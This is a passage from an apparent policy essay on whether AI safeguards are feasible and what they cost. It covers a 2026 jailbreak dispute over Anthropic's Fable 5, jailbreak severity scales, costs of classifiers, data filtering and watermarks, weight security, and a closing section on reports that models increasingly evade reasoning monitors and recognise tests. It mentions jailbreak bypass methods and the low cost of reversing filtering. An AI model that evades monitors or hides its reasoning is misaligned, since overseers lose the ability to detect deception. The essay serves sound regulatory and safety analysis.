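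### A failure rate that somebody can test

None of the three proofs rules out a requirement to keep failures below a certain rate against a certain kind of attacker. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models, reports such a rate in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which gives, for each of 54 models, the chance that a single jailbreak attempt gets help with chemical weapons. In November 2026 the figure was 5.7 percent for Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon and 1.4 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. If a rule had capped the rate at 2 percent on this test, Neon would have failed, but Google could hardly have called the cap impossible to meet, because Astra was already below it.

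Attackers can keep trying, though, and at Astra's rate someone with 50 independent attempts would have about a 50% chance of succeeding at least once. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) therefore recommends plotting success against the number of repeated requests. It also recommends reporting the harm and the attacker's costs separately, because a single success rate combines them. A regulator with that information could set a limit for 100 attempts instead of one, or for an attacker with $10,000 to spend.

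### The order against Fable 5

If press reports are right, the US government came close to demanding a perfect safeguard in June 2026. On 9 June the AI developer Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public. Fable 5 has the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic considered better than all but the most skilled human experts at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic gave Mythos 5 only to selected organisations for defensive work, and relied on classifiers and other safeguards to keep Fable 5's users from the underlying model's most dangerous abilities.

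Within days, researchers at Amazon found a way past some of these safeguards. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon promptly told Anthropic. On 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the bypass to White House officials during a call about something else, and they referred him to the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. Jassy told Bessent he was worried about the hacking abilities of all the leading models.

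The next day the government told Anthropic to fix the bypass or withdraw the models, and the Commerce Department gave it 90 minutes. Shortly after 5 p.m. the department imposed export controls that required Anthropic to get permission before any foreign national could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5, even inside the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so by 10 p.m. it had switched off both models for everyone. The US government had never explicitly restricted the release of a leading AI model before.

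The government did not publish the order. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) points out that officials had not explained publicly what Anthropic must do to have it lifted. Outsiders therefore could not judge whether the demand was feasible. WIRED reported that officials wanted safeguards that nobody could circumvent, which security experts said was impossible. David Sacks, a presidential adviser on technology, described a much narrower demand, writing that the administration wanted to lift the controls once Anthropic had patched the jailbreak.

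The experts were right about the demand that WIRED described, at least for existing technology. The proof about filters gives them some support, but the test record is better evidence because it concerns real products. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the American think tank CNAS, reports that in April the UK's AI Security Institute took six hours to find a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, meaning a single method that unlocks a wide range of forbidden behaviour. Within hours, the institute also developed a jailbreak for Fable 5 that worked in single exchanges, and within days it had extended this to longer tasks.

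However, developers can make jailbreaks much harder to find. In January Anthropic reported that testers had found no universal jailbreak for one of its defences after more than 1,700 hours and 198,000 attempts, though they did find narrower ones. CNAS concludes that all models are vulnerable in principle but developers can harden them in practice.

Anthropic worded its claim cautiously in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published on the day of the order, writing that it suspected perfect resistance to jailbreaks was "not currently possible for any model provider". This claim is about present technology, so a new invention could overturn it. Anthropic added that if the government recalled every model with a narrow jailbreak, it would essentially halt new releases across the industry. That seems correct, since testers have found narrow jailbreaks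 in every safeguard the industry uses. But the objection would not apply to a recall standard that tolerated minor failures.

### How serious the bypass was

According to Anthropic's first statement, the technique had revealed a few minor, already known software flaws, which other public models could find without a jailbreak. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), published on 30 June, adds that in one case Fable 5 had also written code demonstrating how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic tested eight other models, including its own much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, and all of them could produce the same demonstration. It concluded that the bypass had exposed none of the abilities that made Mythos 5 unusually dangerous.

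Sacks rejected this view. Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026) reports his argument that the bypass defeated the barrier between a consumer product and a cyberweapon, and that it was hard to call that anything but serious. The news site Semafor reported that the White House also acted partly because it suspected that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic replied that the White House had not mentioned this when they discussed the jailbreak.

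Anthropic looked at what the technique had produced, while Sacks was concerned with what the model could do if its safeguards failed. Anthropic's evidence is more specific, and the government has published nothing comparable. But Anthropic ran the comparison itself and had a lot to gain from the result. The comparison also doesn't show how much more a skilled attacker could have extracted with the same technique.

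Amazon's warning lends some support to the government's case, because the company had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic and stood to lose money if the warning damaged the business. The parts suppliers who warned about catalytic converters in 1973 were in a similar position. But Jassy was concerned about all the leading models, which suggests that he did not think Fable 5 was the only problem.

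Anthropic's safeguards had failed at something they were supposed to do, even if the harm was small. In July Anthropic published a list of what Fable 5's classifiers should block, which included developing exploits. Finding flaws that other models can also find was in a lower category, where Anthropic expected to allow many requests and blocked others only as a precaution.

### Whether Anthropic refused to fix it

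Sacks wrote that the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the bypass or withdraw the model, and that Amodei had refused. A source close to Anthropic told Herrera and Nolan that the ultimatum came without warning, and that the company had argued the bypass was simple and gave users only what they could get from other models.

These accounts agree on more than they seem to. Anthropic evidently did not withdraw Fable 5 voluntarily that afternoon and did not think the bypass justified doing so. Amazon had also told Anthropic about the bypass before the government called. But there is no public evidence that Anthropic refused to work on a fix at all, and 90 minutes was very little time to train and test a new classifier. CNAS describes this more carefully than Sacks does, saying that Anthropic "did not immediately fix the jailbreak".

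Talks in Washington deadlocked on 16 June. Two days later, Politico reported that the two sides were working on a deal to restore access and develop a common way to judge when a jailbreak is dangerous.

### What Anthropic achieved in 18 days

On 26 June the government let a group of American organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 went back on sale the next day.

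In the meantime Anthropic had worked with the government to train a new classifier, which it says blocks the technique in Amazon's report in over 99 percent of cases. When the classifier blocks a request, a weaker model answers instead. Anthropic acknowledges that the new classifier flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. It had already set Fable 5's classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless, to reduce the chance of a dangerous one getting through. It has not said how much the false positive rate rose, so nobody outside the company can calculate how much the fix disrupts legitimate use.

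The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's AI testing body, examined both the old and the new safeguards. Anthropic announced that CAISI's researchers agreed they were "extraordinarily strong", but gave no test results from CAISI. CAISI's approval would carry some weight, because it belongs to the Commerce Department, which had imposed the controls. If CAISI did rate the old safeguards that highly, it is harder to understand why the department considered them too weak for a product on sale.

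Anthropic never met the absolute demand. In the same announcement, it wrote that making a model fully resistant to jailbreaks is probably impossible and that it expected people to find more. It met the narrower demand, to block the reported technique, within 18 days of the order. In the Yahoo case, Judge Gomez had likewise accepted less than he first ordered. Officials had wanted only the narrower fix from the beginning if Sacks described the government's position correctly, or gave up the absolute demand during the talks if WIRED's account is the correct one.

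The 99 percent figure applies to one technique, and a classifier trained to stop that technique might do much worse against others. The research group FAR.AI has provided some independent evidence on this by measuring how much an attacker would have to spend to reliably jailbreak four models and get help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), which FAR.AI published on 29 July, reports that Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the tests, while Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro could each be reliably jailbroken for under $300. This is good evidence that strong safeguards were feasible for other developers as well, though it does not show that the two models that withstood the tests were unbreakable.

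### A scale for the severity of jailbreaks

The dispute was hard to settle partly because nobody had agreed how bad a jailbreak must be before a government should act. A source told Axios' *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation* that an agreed way of assessing severity might have avoided the export controls. Anthropic began drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other companies, and had published an early version by 3 July, when SecurityBrief UK reported on it. It covers only jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks, and scores them on four criteria:

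| Criterion | What it measures | When the score is high |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools they already have | It considerably speeds up the work of experts |
| Breadth | How many targets or kinds of attack the technique works for | One technique works for many |
| Ease of weaponization | How much effort and skill an attacker needs to turn the technique into an attack | It works on the first or second try |
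| Discoverability | How easily attackers can obtain the technique | It is already public |

The four scores combine to give a level from 0 to 4, and each level is several times more serious than the one below. Evaluators can raise the level if they think the formula underestimates the danger, but they cannot lower it. If the capability gain is zero, the jailbreak is level 0 regardless of its other scores.

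Capability gain depends on what other tools can do at the time. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. If someone had jailbroken a model to find the flaw just before then, when no other tool could, the jailbreak would have scored well above zero. The same jailbreak would be at level 0 today, because every scanner detects Log4Shell.

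This makes sense for a flaw that most organisations have repaired. It is less convincing for abilities that stay dangerous however many models have them. If every leading model could be tricked into writing the same destructive program, each developer could point to the others and give its own jailbreak a zero. In June, CNAS proposed a rival scale that also has four criteria and gives a low score to abilities that are already available. Its main addition is a distinction between jailbreaks that work only in a single exchange and those that also work in long tasks the model carries out by itself.

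Neither scale would have settled the June dispute without further evidence. On Anthropic's account, the Fable 5 bypass gave no capability gain and would be at level 0. Sacks believed it unlocked a cyberweapon, which would put it much higher. Someone other than Anthropic would have had to repeat the comparison with weaker models to determine which account was right. CNAS wants CAISI and the National Security Agency to do this for every reported jailbreak.

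Anthropic also opened a programme for people to report cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* calls it unusually transparent because researchers do not have to sign a confidentiality agreement and may warn other developers about the techniques they report. But the programme does not pay researchers, and it excludes jailbreaks that help with biological or chemical weapons. Most other developers exclude all jailbreaks from their reporting programmes.

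By August the White House had announced its own framework for evaluating the most advanced models, but Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026) report in *AISN #79* that it was not making the framework public. If a developer objected that the framework was infeasible, outsiders would therefore have trouble checking the claim.

In November the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, proposed a rating system for jailbreaks modelled on the one security experts use for ordinary software flaws. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) lists capability gain, scope and ease of deployment among the criteria, which closely match three of the four in Anthropic's draft from about four months earlier. To turn a rating into a requirement, a regulator would still have to specify which level obliges a developer to withdraw a model and how long the developer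 has to fix a less serious jailbreak.

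## What is known about the cost of particular AI safeguards

A developer may agree that a jailbreak is serious but object that preventing it would cost too much. Researchers have measured the cost of classifiers and of filtering training data fairly well. They have some evidence on the cost of watermarking text, but mostly forecasts and opinions on the cost of protecting models from theft and of complying with AI laws as a whole.

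### Classifiers that block dangerous requests

Classifiers use extra computing power and inconvenience users when they block harmless requests. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025), a paper by researchers at Anthropic, gives figures for both effects in a system where one classifier reads the user's request and another reads the model's reply as it appears. The system increased the computing power needed to run the model by 23.7 percent and the refusal rate for ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points.

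Sharma and colleagues thought the extra computing and refusals were acceptable for everyday use. A year later, another Anthropic team, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), wrote in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that both had limited the system's viability. They were presenting a replacement, so they had some reason to emphasize the original's faults.

The replacement saves money by checking most traffic with a probe, a simple formula that estimates whether an exchange is harmful from the internal numbers a model produces as it writes. The probe adds almost no computation because the model has to produce those numbers anyway. It sends about 5.5 percent of exchanges to a larger classifier, which checks the request and the reply together. This helps against attackers who tell the model to call dangerous chemicals "food flavorings" so that the reply looks innocent on its own. Because a false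 alarm from the probe leads only to a second check, the probe can be set to flag exchanges on weaker evidence.

Cunningham and colleagues tried the new system on a month of real traffic in December 2025, and compared it with their own version of the 2025 design and two intermediate designs:

| System | Extra computing cost (2025 design = 100) | Serious jailbreaks per million test attempts | Share of real traffic refused |
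|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for requests and replies (2025 design) | 100 | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads both together | 150 | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a larger classifier (final system) | 3.5 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

If the 2025 design added 23.7 percent to the cost of running a model, a newer design that needs only 3.5 percent as much computing power would add about 0.8 percent. This is consistent with the figure of roughly 1 percent in Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*.

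The improvement in refusals is less certain. Anthropic's announcement reports an 87 percent drop, from the original rate of 0.38 percent to 0.05 percent. But when Cunningham and colleagues rebuilt the 2025 design, it refused only 0.073 percent of traffic, so the drop in their comparison is about a third. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers*, a summary of the first study, also reports that the original increase of 0.38 percentage points was not statistically significant. Either way, the new system refuses very few requests, and some of those may have been dangerous.

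The evidence that the final system also stops more attacks than the 2025 design is encouraging but limited. Testers found 13 serious jailbreaks in 695,000 attempts against the 2025 design and one in 198,000 attempts against the final system. If the final system were no better, they would have expected to find 3.7, with about a 12 percent chance of finding one or none.

Anyone quoting such results should also check that the cost and protection figures describe the same version. In the 2025 study, a prototype withstood more than 3,000 hours of attacks by human testers, but it refused far more requests than the other version. The version that refused fewer requests blocked over 95 percent of jailbreak attempts in automated tests, but someone found a universal jailbreak when Anthropic challenged the public to break its classifiers.

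A low average refusal rate can also hide a heavy burden on a few users. Suppose one request in 1,000 comes from a professional biologist, and a classifier blocks half of those requests and no others. The average refusal rate is only 0.05 percent, but biologists may find the model nearly useless.

*RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) found that this burden varies widely between developers. Researchers gave 19 models the same 141 protein-design requests, and refusal rates ranged from 0.1 to 94.6 percent. Some refusals may have been justified, because each task came in three versions, about a harmless human protein, a protein from a dangerous microbe, and a toxin or a microbe under strict legal control.

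To allow for this, the researchers scored each model by subtracting the share of harmless requests it refused from the share of high-risk requests it refused. A perfect filter would score 1, and a model that refused everything would score 0. xAI's Grok 4.20 scored highest, at 0.787, though six models refused more often. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 scored 65 percent lower than its predecessors and was no better at catching high-risk requests. The researchers work for a company that had run into such refusals, but their method is public and others can repeat it. The method measures how models respond to plain requests, so a model with a good score may still be easy to jailbreak.

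Some of the burden that safeguards place on users comes from rushed releases. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked, because refining the classifier first would have delayed the model by weeks or months. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that an update in August cut these blocks by about 85 percent, though professional biologists still could not use the model for much of their work.

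### Removing dangerous text before training

Classifiers run on the developer's computers, so they do not protect open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without them. A developer can also train an open-weight model to refuse dangerous requests, but a user can usually undo that with a few hundred steps of fine-tuning (further training). The developer also cannot simply delete dangerous knowledge from a trained model. In a *Position Paper on v2 of the draft GPAI Code*, a group of AI companies told the EU that there is no way to remove data from a model after training. They were discussing copyright complaints, but the same difficulty applies to dangerous knowledge.

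Filtering instead removes the text before training. Earlier researchers had warned that filtering hundreds of millions of documents was expensive and prone to error. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested filtering by training several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that store what a model has learned). All the models were trained on the same amount of text, about 550 billion tokens (word fragments), but for some the text was filtered.

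A computer program first flagged documents that contained at least two terms from a list of words related to biological threats. It flagged 8 to 9 percent of all documents. A small AI classifier, which needed more computation, could then read only the flagged documents and put back the harmless ones. The strictest version of the filter skipped the classifier and removed every flagged document.

Filtering took less than 1 percent of the computing power used for training. It ran for about a day and a half on 80 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which would cost around $11,500 at $4 per chip-hour. The filtered models did much worse on questions about biological threats, and on one type of test they did no better than chance. The researchers saw no decline in general knowledge or common sense.

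O'Brien and colleagues then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the models on papers about the filtered subjects. The filtered models resisted for up to 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens, more than ten times as long as models with the best safeguards added after training. But 305 million tokens is only about 1/1,800 of the text used to train the models. They acknowledge that anyone able to run 100 steps could probably run several thousand more at little extra cost.

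*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) puts that cost at about $50 for one run, and less than $100 to reverse the safeguard. These figures apply only if the attacker already has suitable text. Collecting it may be harder, since the dataset and tests that O'Brien and colleagues used had cost their creators over $200,000, and a truly dangerous collection would require rarer expertise.

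Maiwald and colleagues also tested filtering on models that predict the properties of proteins, which developers usually release openly. Leaving viral proteins out of the training data made the models worse at tasks involving viruses and hardly affected other tasks. Most of the effect came from one family, the retroviruses. Fine-tuning on the missing proteins restored the lost performance for no more than about $80 of computing, even for the largest model. The cost rose with model size, but the largest model had only 3 billion parameters.

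*DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, November 2026) introduced a stronger method, which filtered the training text and also repeatedly pushed the model away from the unwanted knowledge while it learned everything else. For a model with 1 billion parameters, an attacker needed over 20 times as much text to restore the knowledge as after filtering alone. The experiment used ordinary medical papers, so the result may not carry over to weapons. If it did, an attacker would still need little computing power, but one who already had trouble finding enough text would find it much harder.

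Filtering has limits that more computing power would not remove. A filtered model can still use dangerous information that someone supplies, for example through a search tool. O'Brien and colleagues partly prevented this by adding a safeguard after training, but none of their models withstood fine-tuning combined with supplied documents. Their models were also much less capable than leading ones, and they tested factual knowledge rather than the ability to carry out an attack. Filtering for a narrow subject takes little computing power, so the claim that nothing can be done for open-weight models is false, although no method tested so far has made such a safeguard permanent.

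In written evidence to a House of Lords committee, made public in January 2024, OpenAI said it would be "impossible to train today's leading AI models without using copyrighted materials". In 2025 a group led by the research organisation EleutherAI released the Common Pile, 8 terabytes of public-domain and openly licensed text, and trained two 7-billion-parameter models on it. They performed about as well as the Llama 1 and Llama 2 models of the same size, which Meta had trained on ordinary web text. This shows that a useful model is possible without unlicensed works, but Llama 2 dates from 2023 and was far from the best model even then. Strictly speaking, the result does not test OpenAI's statement, because most openly licensed works are still under copyright. It also does not show what a developer could achieve by paying for licences, as OpenAI has done with several publishers.

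### Watermarks in AI text

In an August 2024 update to *Understanding the source of what we see and hear online*, OpenAI explained why it had not released a watermark for ChatGPT's text. It wrote that the method was highly accurate but that users could defeat it by having another model reword the text. It also worried that a watermark might stigmatise people who use AI to write in a second language. These objections concerned robustness and the effect on users, not whether OpenAI could build the watermark.

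Two years later, Anthropic announced that future Claude models would watermark their text. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) explains that the watermark uses a version of SynthID-Text, a method from Google DeepMind. A language model often has several equally good candidates for the next word and uses a random number to pick one. The watermark replaces that number with one calculated from a secret key and the previous few words.

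A simplified example shows how this leaves a trace. Suppose the model draws two suitable words at each step, and the key labels a random half of all words as winners for that step. If the model has drawn a winner, it uses it. It will choose a winner three-quarters of the time, while a writer without the key would do so half the time. The winners change from step to step, so no word becomes more common overall.

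A watermarked passage with 10 such choices would typically have 7 or 8 winners, but ordinary text has at least 8 about 5 percent of the time. With 200 choices, a watermarked passage would have about 150 winners, which ordinary text practically never reaches. Short watermarked passages are therefore hard to identify. Watermarked computer code and factual statements are also hard to identify, because the model often has only one correct word to choose from.

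According to Anthropic, the watermark adds no tokens and has a negligible effect on speed. The best evidence on quality comes from Google DeepMind, which applied SynthID-Text to a portion of Gemini responses and compared how often users gave watermarked and unwatermarked responses a thumbs up or thumbs down. The trial covered nearly 20 million responses and found no statistically significant difference. Most users never rate an answer, so the trial could have missed a subtle loss of quality, but human raters who compared answers side by side did not notice one either. Anthropic says its internal tests also found no loss of quality, but it gives no figures.

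Anthropic has not published detection rates for the watermark, so how well it works is much less clear. The company expects light editing to leave some of the mark and a complete rewrite to remove it. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) adds that the mark may appear in text that a person wrote and Claude only translated or proofread. A match therefore shows that Claude was probably involved, but not that it wrote the text. Each company also has its own key, so finding out whether any AI wrote an essay would require checking with every company.

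Anthropic introduced the watermark to comply with the marking rule in the EU's AI Act. In July 2026 it signed the EU's code of practice on marking, which has around 190 signatories. In *How Claude marks AI-generated content*, Anthropic promises that models launched in the EU since 2 August will have marks from the first day, wherever people use them. It had no durable way to limit the watermark to Europe. A developer would now find it hard to argue that marking text is too expensive, but could still argue, with good evidence, that determined editing removes the marks.

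### Shutdown duties and open-weight models

California's SB 1047, a 2024 AI safety bill, would have required developers to be able to shut down models that took more than 10²⁶ calculations and $100 million to train. ITPro's *Lawmakers and startups lock horns over California AI legislation* reports that the start-up investor Y Combinator organised a protest letter with more than 140 companies. They warned that the "killswitch" could amount to a ban on open-source AI. They also argued that developers should not be liable when other people misuse their models, that the bill's size threshold would soon be arbitrary, and that its terms were too vague.

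Only the objection to the killswitch was about engineering. That objection was correct for any rule covering every copy of an open-weight model, because nobody can recall downloaded copies. However, the bill's final text defined a full shutdown as stopping a model's training and the operation of any versions the developer itself controlled. A developer of open-weight models could have done that by switching off its own computers.

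The claim about a ban was also premature. Meta's largest open-weight model at the time, Llama 3.1 405B, had taken about 3.8 × 10²⁵ calculations to train, less than half the bill's threshold. Later models might have crossed it.

The objection to liability was harder to resolve. Amendments in August 2024 replaced a duty to give "reasonable assurance" of safety with one to take "reasonable care", and dropped the threat of perjury charges. Anyone who spent more than $10 million fine-tuning a model, and used enough computing power, would become responsible for the new version. But the original developer would still have to take reasonable care that cheaper modifications did not create an unreasonable risk of catastrophe.

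This legal duty also raised an engineering problem, because nobody knew how to make an open-weight model that resisted even cheap modifications. The later experiments on filtering support the companies on this point, since an attacker who already has the right text can undo the safeguard for less than $100. But the duty was to take reasonable care, not to guarantee safety. A developer could have met it by showing that its model would not give much help with a catastrophe even after fine-tuning, or by keeping a more dangerous model on its own computers. The companies were right that the bill might have stopped them from releasing some models openly. Whether that would have been a fault in the bill depends on how dangerous those models were.

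The largest developers focused on other issues. OpenAI opposed the bill in August 2024, mainly because it thought the federal government should regulate AI and that the bill would drive engineers out of California. Anthropic, which had asked for many of the amendments, concluded that the revised bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September, objecting mainly that it singled out models by their size and cost, regardless of whether anyone used them for risky purposes.

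### Protection of models from theft

A thief who copies a model's weights can run it without any of the developer's classifiers. The second draft of the EU's code for general-purpose models, published in December 2024, therefore included detailed rules on storing weights. In their position paper, the companies asked the EU to delete the rules on storage and access. They called the security controls untested and potentially a disproportionate burden. They also objected to a requirement to keep weights on dedicated devices when the code could have set a security goal, which is an argument for a performance standard. Finally, they argued that existing intellectual property law already protected the weights, but that protection is irrelevant if the thief is a foreign intelligence service.

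In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), the American research organisation RAND defined five levels of security. The highest is meant to stop most top-priority operations by the world's most capable states. RAND concluded that this was not currently possible and would probably require help from national security agencies. Developers have taken much the same position. When Anthropic introduced stronger security in May 2025, it did not aim to stop state programmes that specifically targeted the company. In February 2026 it revised its safety policy and cited RAND's highest level as an example of something one company might be unable to achieve alone.

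Google DeepMind says in its safety framework that one developer's security benefits society much less if other developers of similar models are careless. That would make the safeguard less useful, but it is no reason to think a single firm cannot build it.

The claim about the most capable states is plausible. Even the US National Security Agency lost control of some of its hacking tools, which a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published in 2016 and 2017. Developers also depend on chips, software and buildings that other companies supply. But the claim comes from firms that would have to pay for better security, and RAND's judgment was about what was possible in 2024. Even if the claim is true, it doesn't justify neglecting cheaper measures that RAND recommended, such as keeping fewer copies of the weights and giving fewer employees access to them. These would stop many criminals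 and make a state's task harder. The final EU code, from July 2025, partly reflects this distinction by requiring a security goal that covers at least insiders and attackers who do not work for a state.

Developers rarely publish their security budgets, so there are few public figures for what these measures cost. The absence of known thefts is weak evidence that the measures work, since a competent spy would try to leave no trace.

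### The cost of complying with AI laws

Rival forecasts of the cost of the EU's AI Act appeared within months of the first proposal in April 2021. *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* cites two figures that critics of the Act often repeat: an extra cost of up to 17 percent for an AI system and a bill of up to €400,000. Both go back to a study that the Brussels think tank CEPS and two consultancies did for the European Commission.

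The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that generally opposes strict technology regulation, used the study's figures to forecast in July 2021 that the Act would cost Europe €31 billion over five years and reduce investment in AI by almost 20 percent. Researchers at CEPS objected that the 17 percent applied only to systems that the Act classed as high-risk, and only if the company was not already doing any of what the Act required. The Commission expected 5 to 15 percent of AI systems to be high-risk. If the share is 10 percent and each of those systems costs 17 percent more, the average increase for all systems is

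0.10 × 17 = 1.7 percent.

The €400,000 figure depends on a similar assumption. It combines the highest estimate for setting up a quality management system, €330,000, with about €71,000 for a year's upkeep. A maker of medical devices probably has such a system already, while a small software company may have to start from nothing. Some small firms could therefore face costs near €400,000, but the figure is a poor estimate of what a typical one would pay.

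Neither forecast is very informative about the developers of the largest models. The 2021 proposal had no separate rules for general-purpose models; the EU added those rules before it adopted the Act in 2024. These developers can use the code of practice to show that they comply.

In their position paper on that code, the companies objected that some measures in the second draft were "not technically feasible". The paper is in the German parliament's register of lobbyists and names no companies. Its clearest examples concern open-weight models. The companies wrote that developers could not possibly make everyone who built on such a model carry out safety evaluations, and that a developer that does not run its own model has no way to keep monitoring it. They also argued that they could not honour copyright holders' objections work by work, because no authoritative list shows who owns which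 works.

The companies called safety evaluations every six months too burdensome and wanted them only after material changes to a model. They described giving outside evaluators access to a model's inner workings as a "red line", citing risks to security and trade secrets. Evaluators can test whether such access is safe, for example by working on the developer's premises. The companies offered no evidence that such access was technically impossible.

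By August 2025 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI had signed the final code. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. The signatures are good evidence that most leading developers thought they could accept the final version, which still calls for outside evaluators in many cases. The companies' earlier objections may still have been true, because the drafters changed the text before the companies signed.

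California passed a narrower law, SB 53, in September 2025. It requires large developers to publish their safety policies and report serious incidents, but it drops SB 1047's liability for catastrophes. In Bloomberg Law's *AI Companies Wrestle With Compliance of California Safety Law* (2025), Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University, said the companies the law covers were "basically already doing these things". The article also describes some difficulties, such as publishing a policy without revealing trade secrets.

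The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) gives some support to Ji's view. It reports that 12 companies published or updated safety frameworks for their most advanced models in 2025, most of them voluntarily. Under SB 53, a company that already has a framework pays extra only for the changes it must make, plus reporting and legal advice. Public figures for these costs are scarce. Low costs would also be weak evidence that stricter rules are cheap, because SB 53 requires so little that is new.

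### Monitoring that becomes harder

The cost of classifiers fell sharply in a year, but other safeguards can become less feasible as models improve. Many AI models write out their reasoning before they answer or act, and developers use other software to check it for signs of deception or sabotage. This is inexpensive and requires no new technology, but it works only if the model writes out the important parts of its reasoning.

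In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that leading models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning and have become better at controlling what their reasoning reveals when asked. In another test, the institute told models to escape from weak simulated enclosures while a monitor watched only their actions. Recent models evaded the monitor more often than older ones.

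Testing before release has a similar problem. Bengio and colleagues found that models now distinguish tests from real use more often than before, so testers could miss a dangerous ability.

The institute instructed models to hide or escape in its tests, so the tests measure what models can do, not how often they do it unprompted. Still, a developer that could honestly promise in 2025 to monitor its model's reasoning may be unable to promise the same for its next model. The developer has some control over this, because its training methods affect how much of the reasoning stays visible. The institute found that no other method can yet fully replace monitoring a model's reasoning.

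## What evidence to require from AI developers

Much of what outsiders know about the cost of AI safeguards comes from figures that developers chose to publish. A regulator judging an infeasibility claim has to ask for more, because the claim changes the developer's incentives. A firm ordinarily wants its product to pass safety tests, but a firm that wants a rule withdrawn gains if its safeguard fails. It can easily make a safeguard fail by putting too little work into it, for example by assigning only two engineers for a month.

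When a developer claims that a safety requirement is infeasible, a regulator could have it commit to a test before it knows the result. *Certified Safe* (2024) proposes a similar process for releasing models, based on how the US government certifies aircraft. The regulator would list the requirements for release while the developer is still training the model, and the developer would then plan an experiment for each one. Aircraft are an easier case because engineers have had decades to learn how to test a wing. The proposal lists the design of reliable experiments among its main unsolved problems.

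### Seven things to ask for

| What the developer should submit | What it helps to test |
|---|---|
| The exact requirement and threshold it cannot meet | Whether the safeguard is impossible in principle, or compliance impossible to measure |
| The attacker or conditions it assumes | Whether a proof of impossibility applies to the rule |
| The designs it tried, with the staff, computing power and time spent | Whether nobody can build the safeguard yet, or only this firm cannot |
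| All test results, including failures | How far existing technology falls short |
| The effect on harmless use | Whether the safeguard conflicts with another aim |
| The cost per request and as a share of revenue | Whether the safeguard costs too much |
| The remaining steps and the time each would take | Whether the deadline is too early |

The developer should quote the rule's wording and give the figure it can reach. An evaluator can test the claim "our best classifier stops 91 percent of the jailbreaks in the test set, and the rule requires 95", but not "we cannot prevent jailbreaks". If the developer says that nobody can measure compliance, it should identify the term that lacks a test. *Towards Regulatable AI Systems* (Shen, Tao and colleagues, 2023) examines two checklists for government purchases of AI in this way. It finds that monitoring is relatively easy once someone has chosen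 a metric, but that choosing one can be hard. For example, experts can measure how often people disagree when they label traffic images, but not what that disagreement implies for the safety of a self-driving car trained on the images.

Feasibility also depends on who is trying to defeat the safeguard. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reports that software can recognise AI training from a data centre's power and network use with 95 percent accuracy, but nobody has systematically tested it against customers who disguise their work. The paper therefore rates the method as ready for cooperative customers but needing more engineering for evasive ones. An AI developer should likewise state the skill, budget and number of attempts it assumes an attacker has. Developers could use the severity scales for jailbreaks to describe some of these assumptions.

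A list of failed designs is weak evidence without a record of the effort put into them, as Chrysler's low spending on emission control showed. The developer should state how many engineers worked on the designs, for how many months, and with how much computing power. It should also explain why it didn't try any promising published method it left out. If a rival succeeded with similar resources, the claim of infeasibility is at most true of that developer.

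Shen and colleagues say developers should test on several independent datasets, include enough hard cases, and report results separately for each level of difficulty. The reported performance should also reflect how common each kind of case is in real use. A developer claiming infeasibility should submit every run, because it could otherwise pick the worst. The evaluator also needs to know how much computing power the tests used. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute warned that lower-budget tests can understate what a model can do (MLex, *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns*, 2026).

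The main measure of the effect on harmless use is the share of harmless requests refused, with separate figures for groups such as biologists whose work resembles misuse. Cost estimates should include staff and lost customers as well as computing power.

A developer that makes a claim about time should name the major remaining steps and give reasons for its estimate of how long each will take, as the D.C. Circuit asked of the EPA in the soot filter case. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites such an estimate for a meter built into a chip to count its calculations, with 18 months to four years for development and another four years before enough chips have the meter. The paper also rates each technology as deployable now, in need of engineering, in need of research because no prototype works, or speculative. A developer that calls a safeguard "years away" should have to say which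 of these it means.

### A worked example

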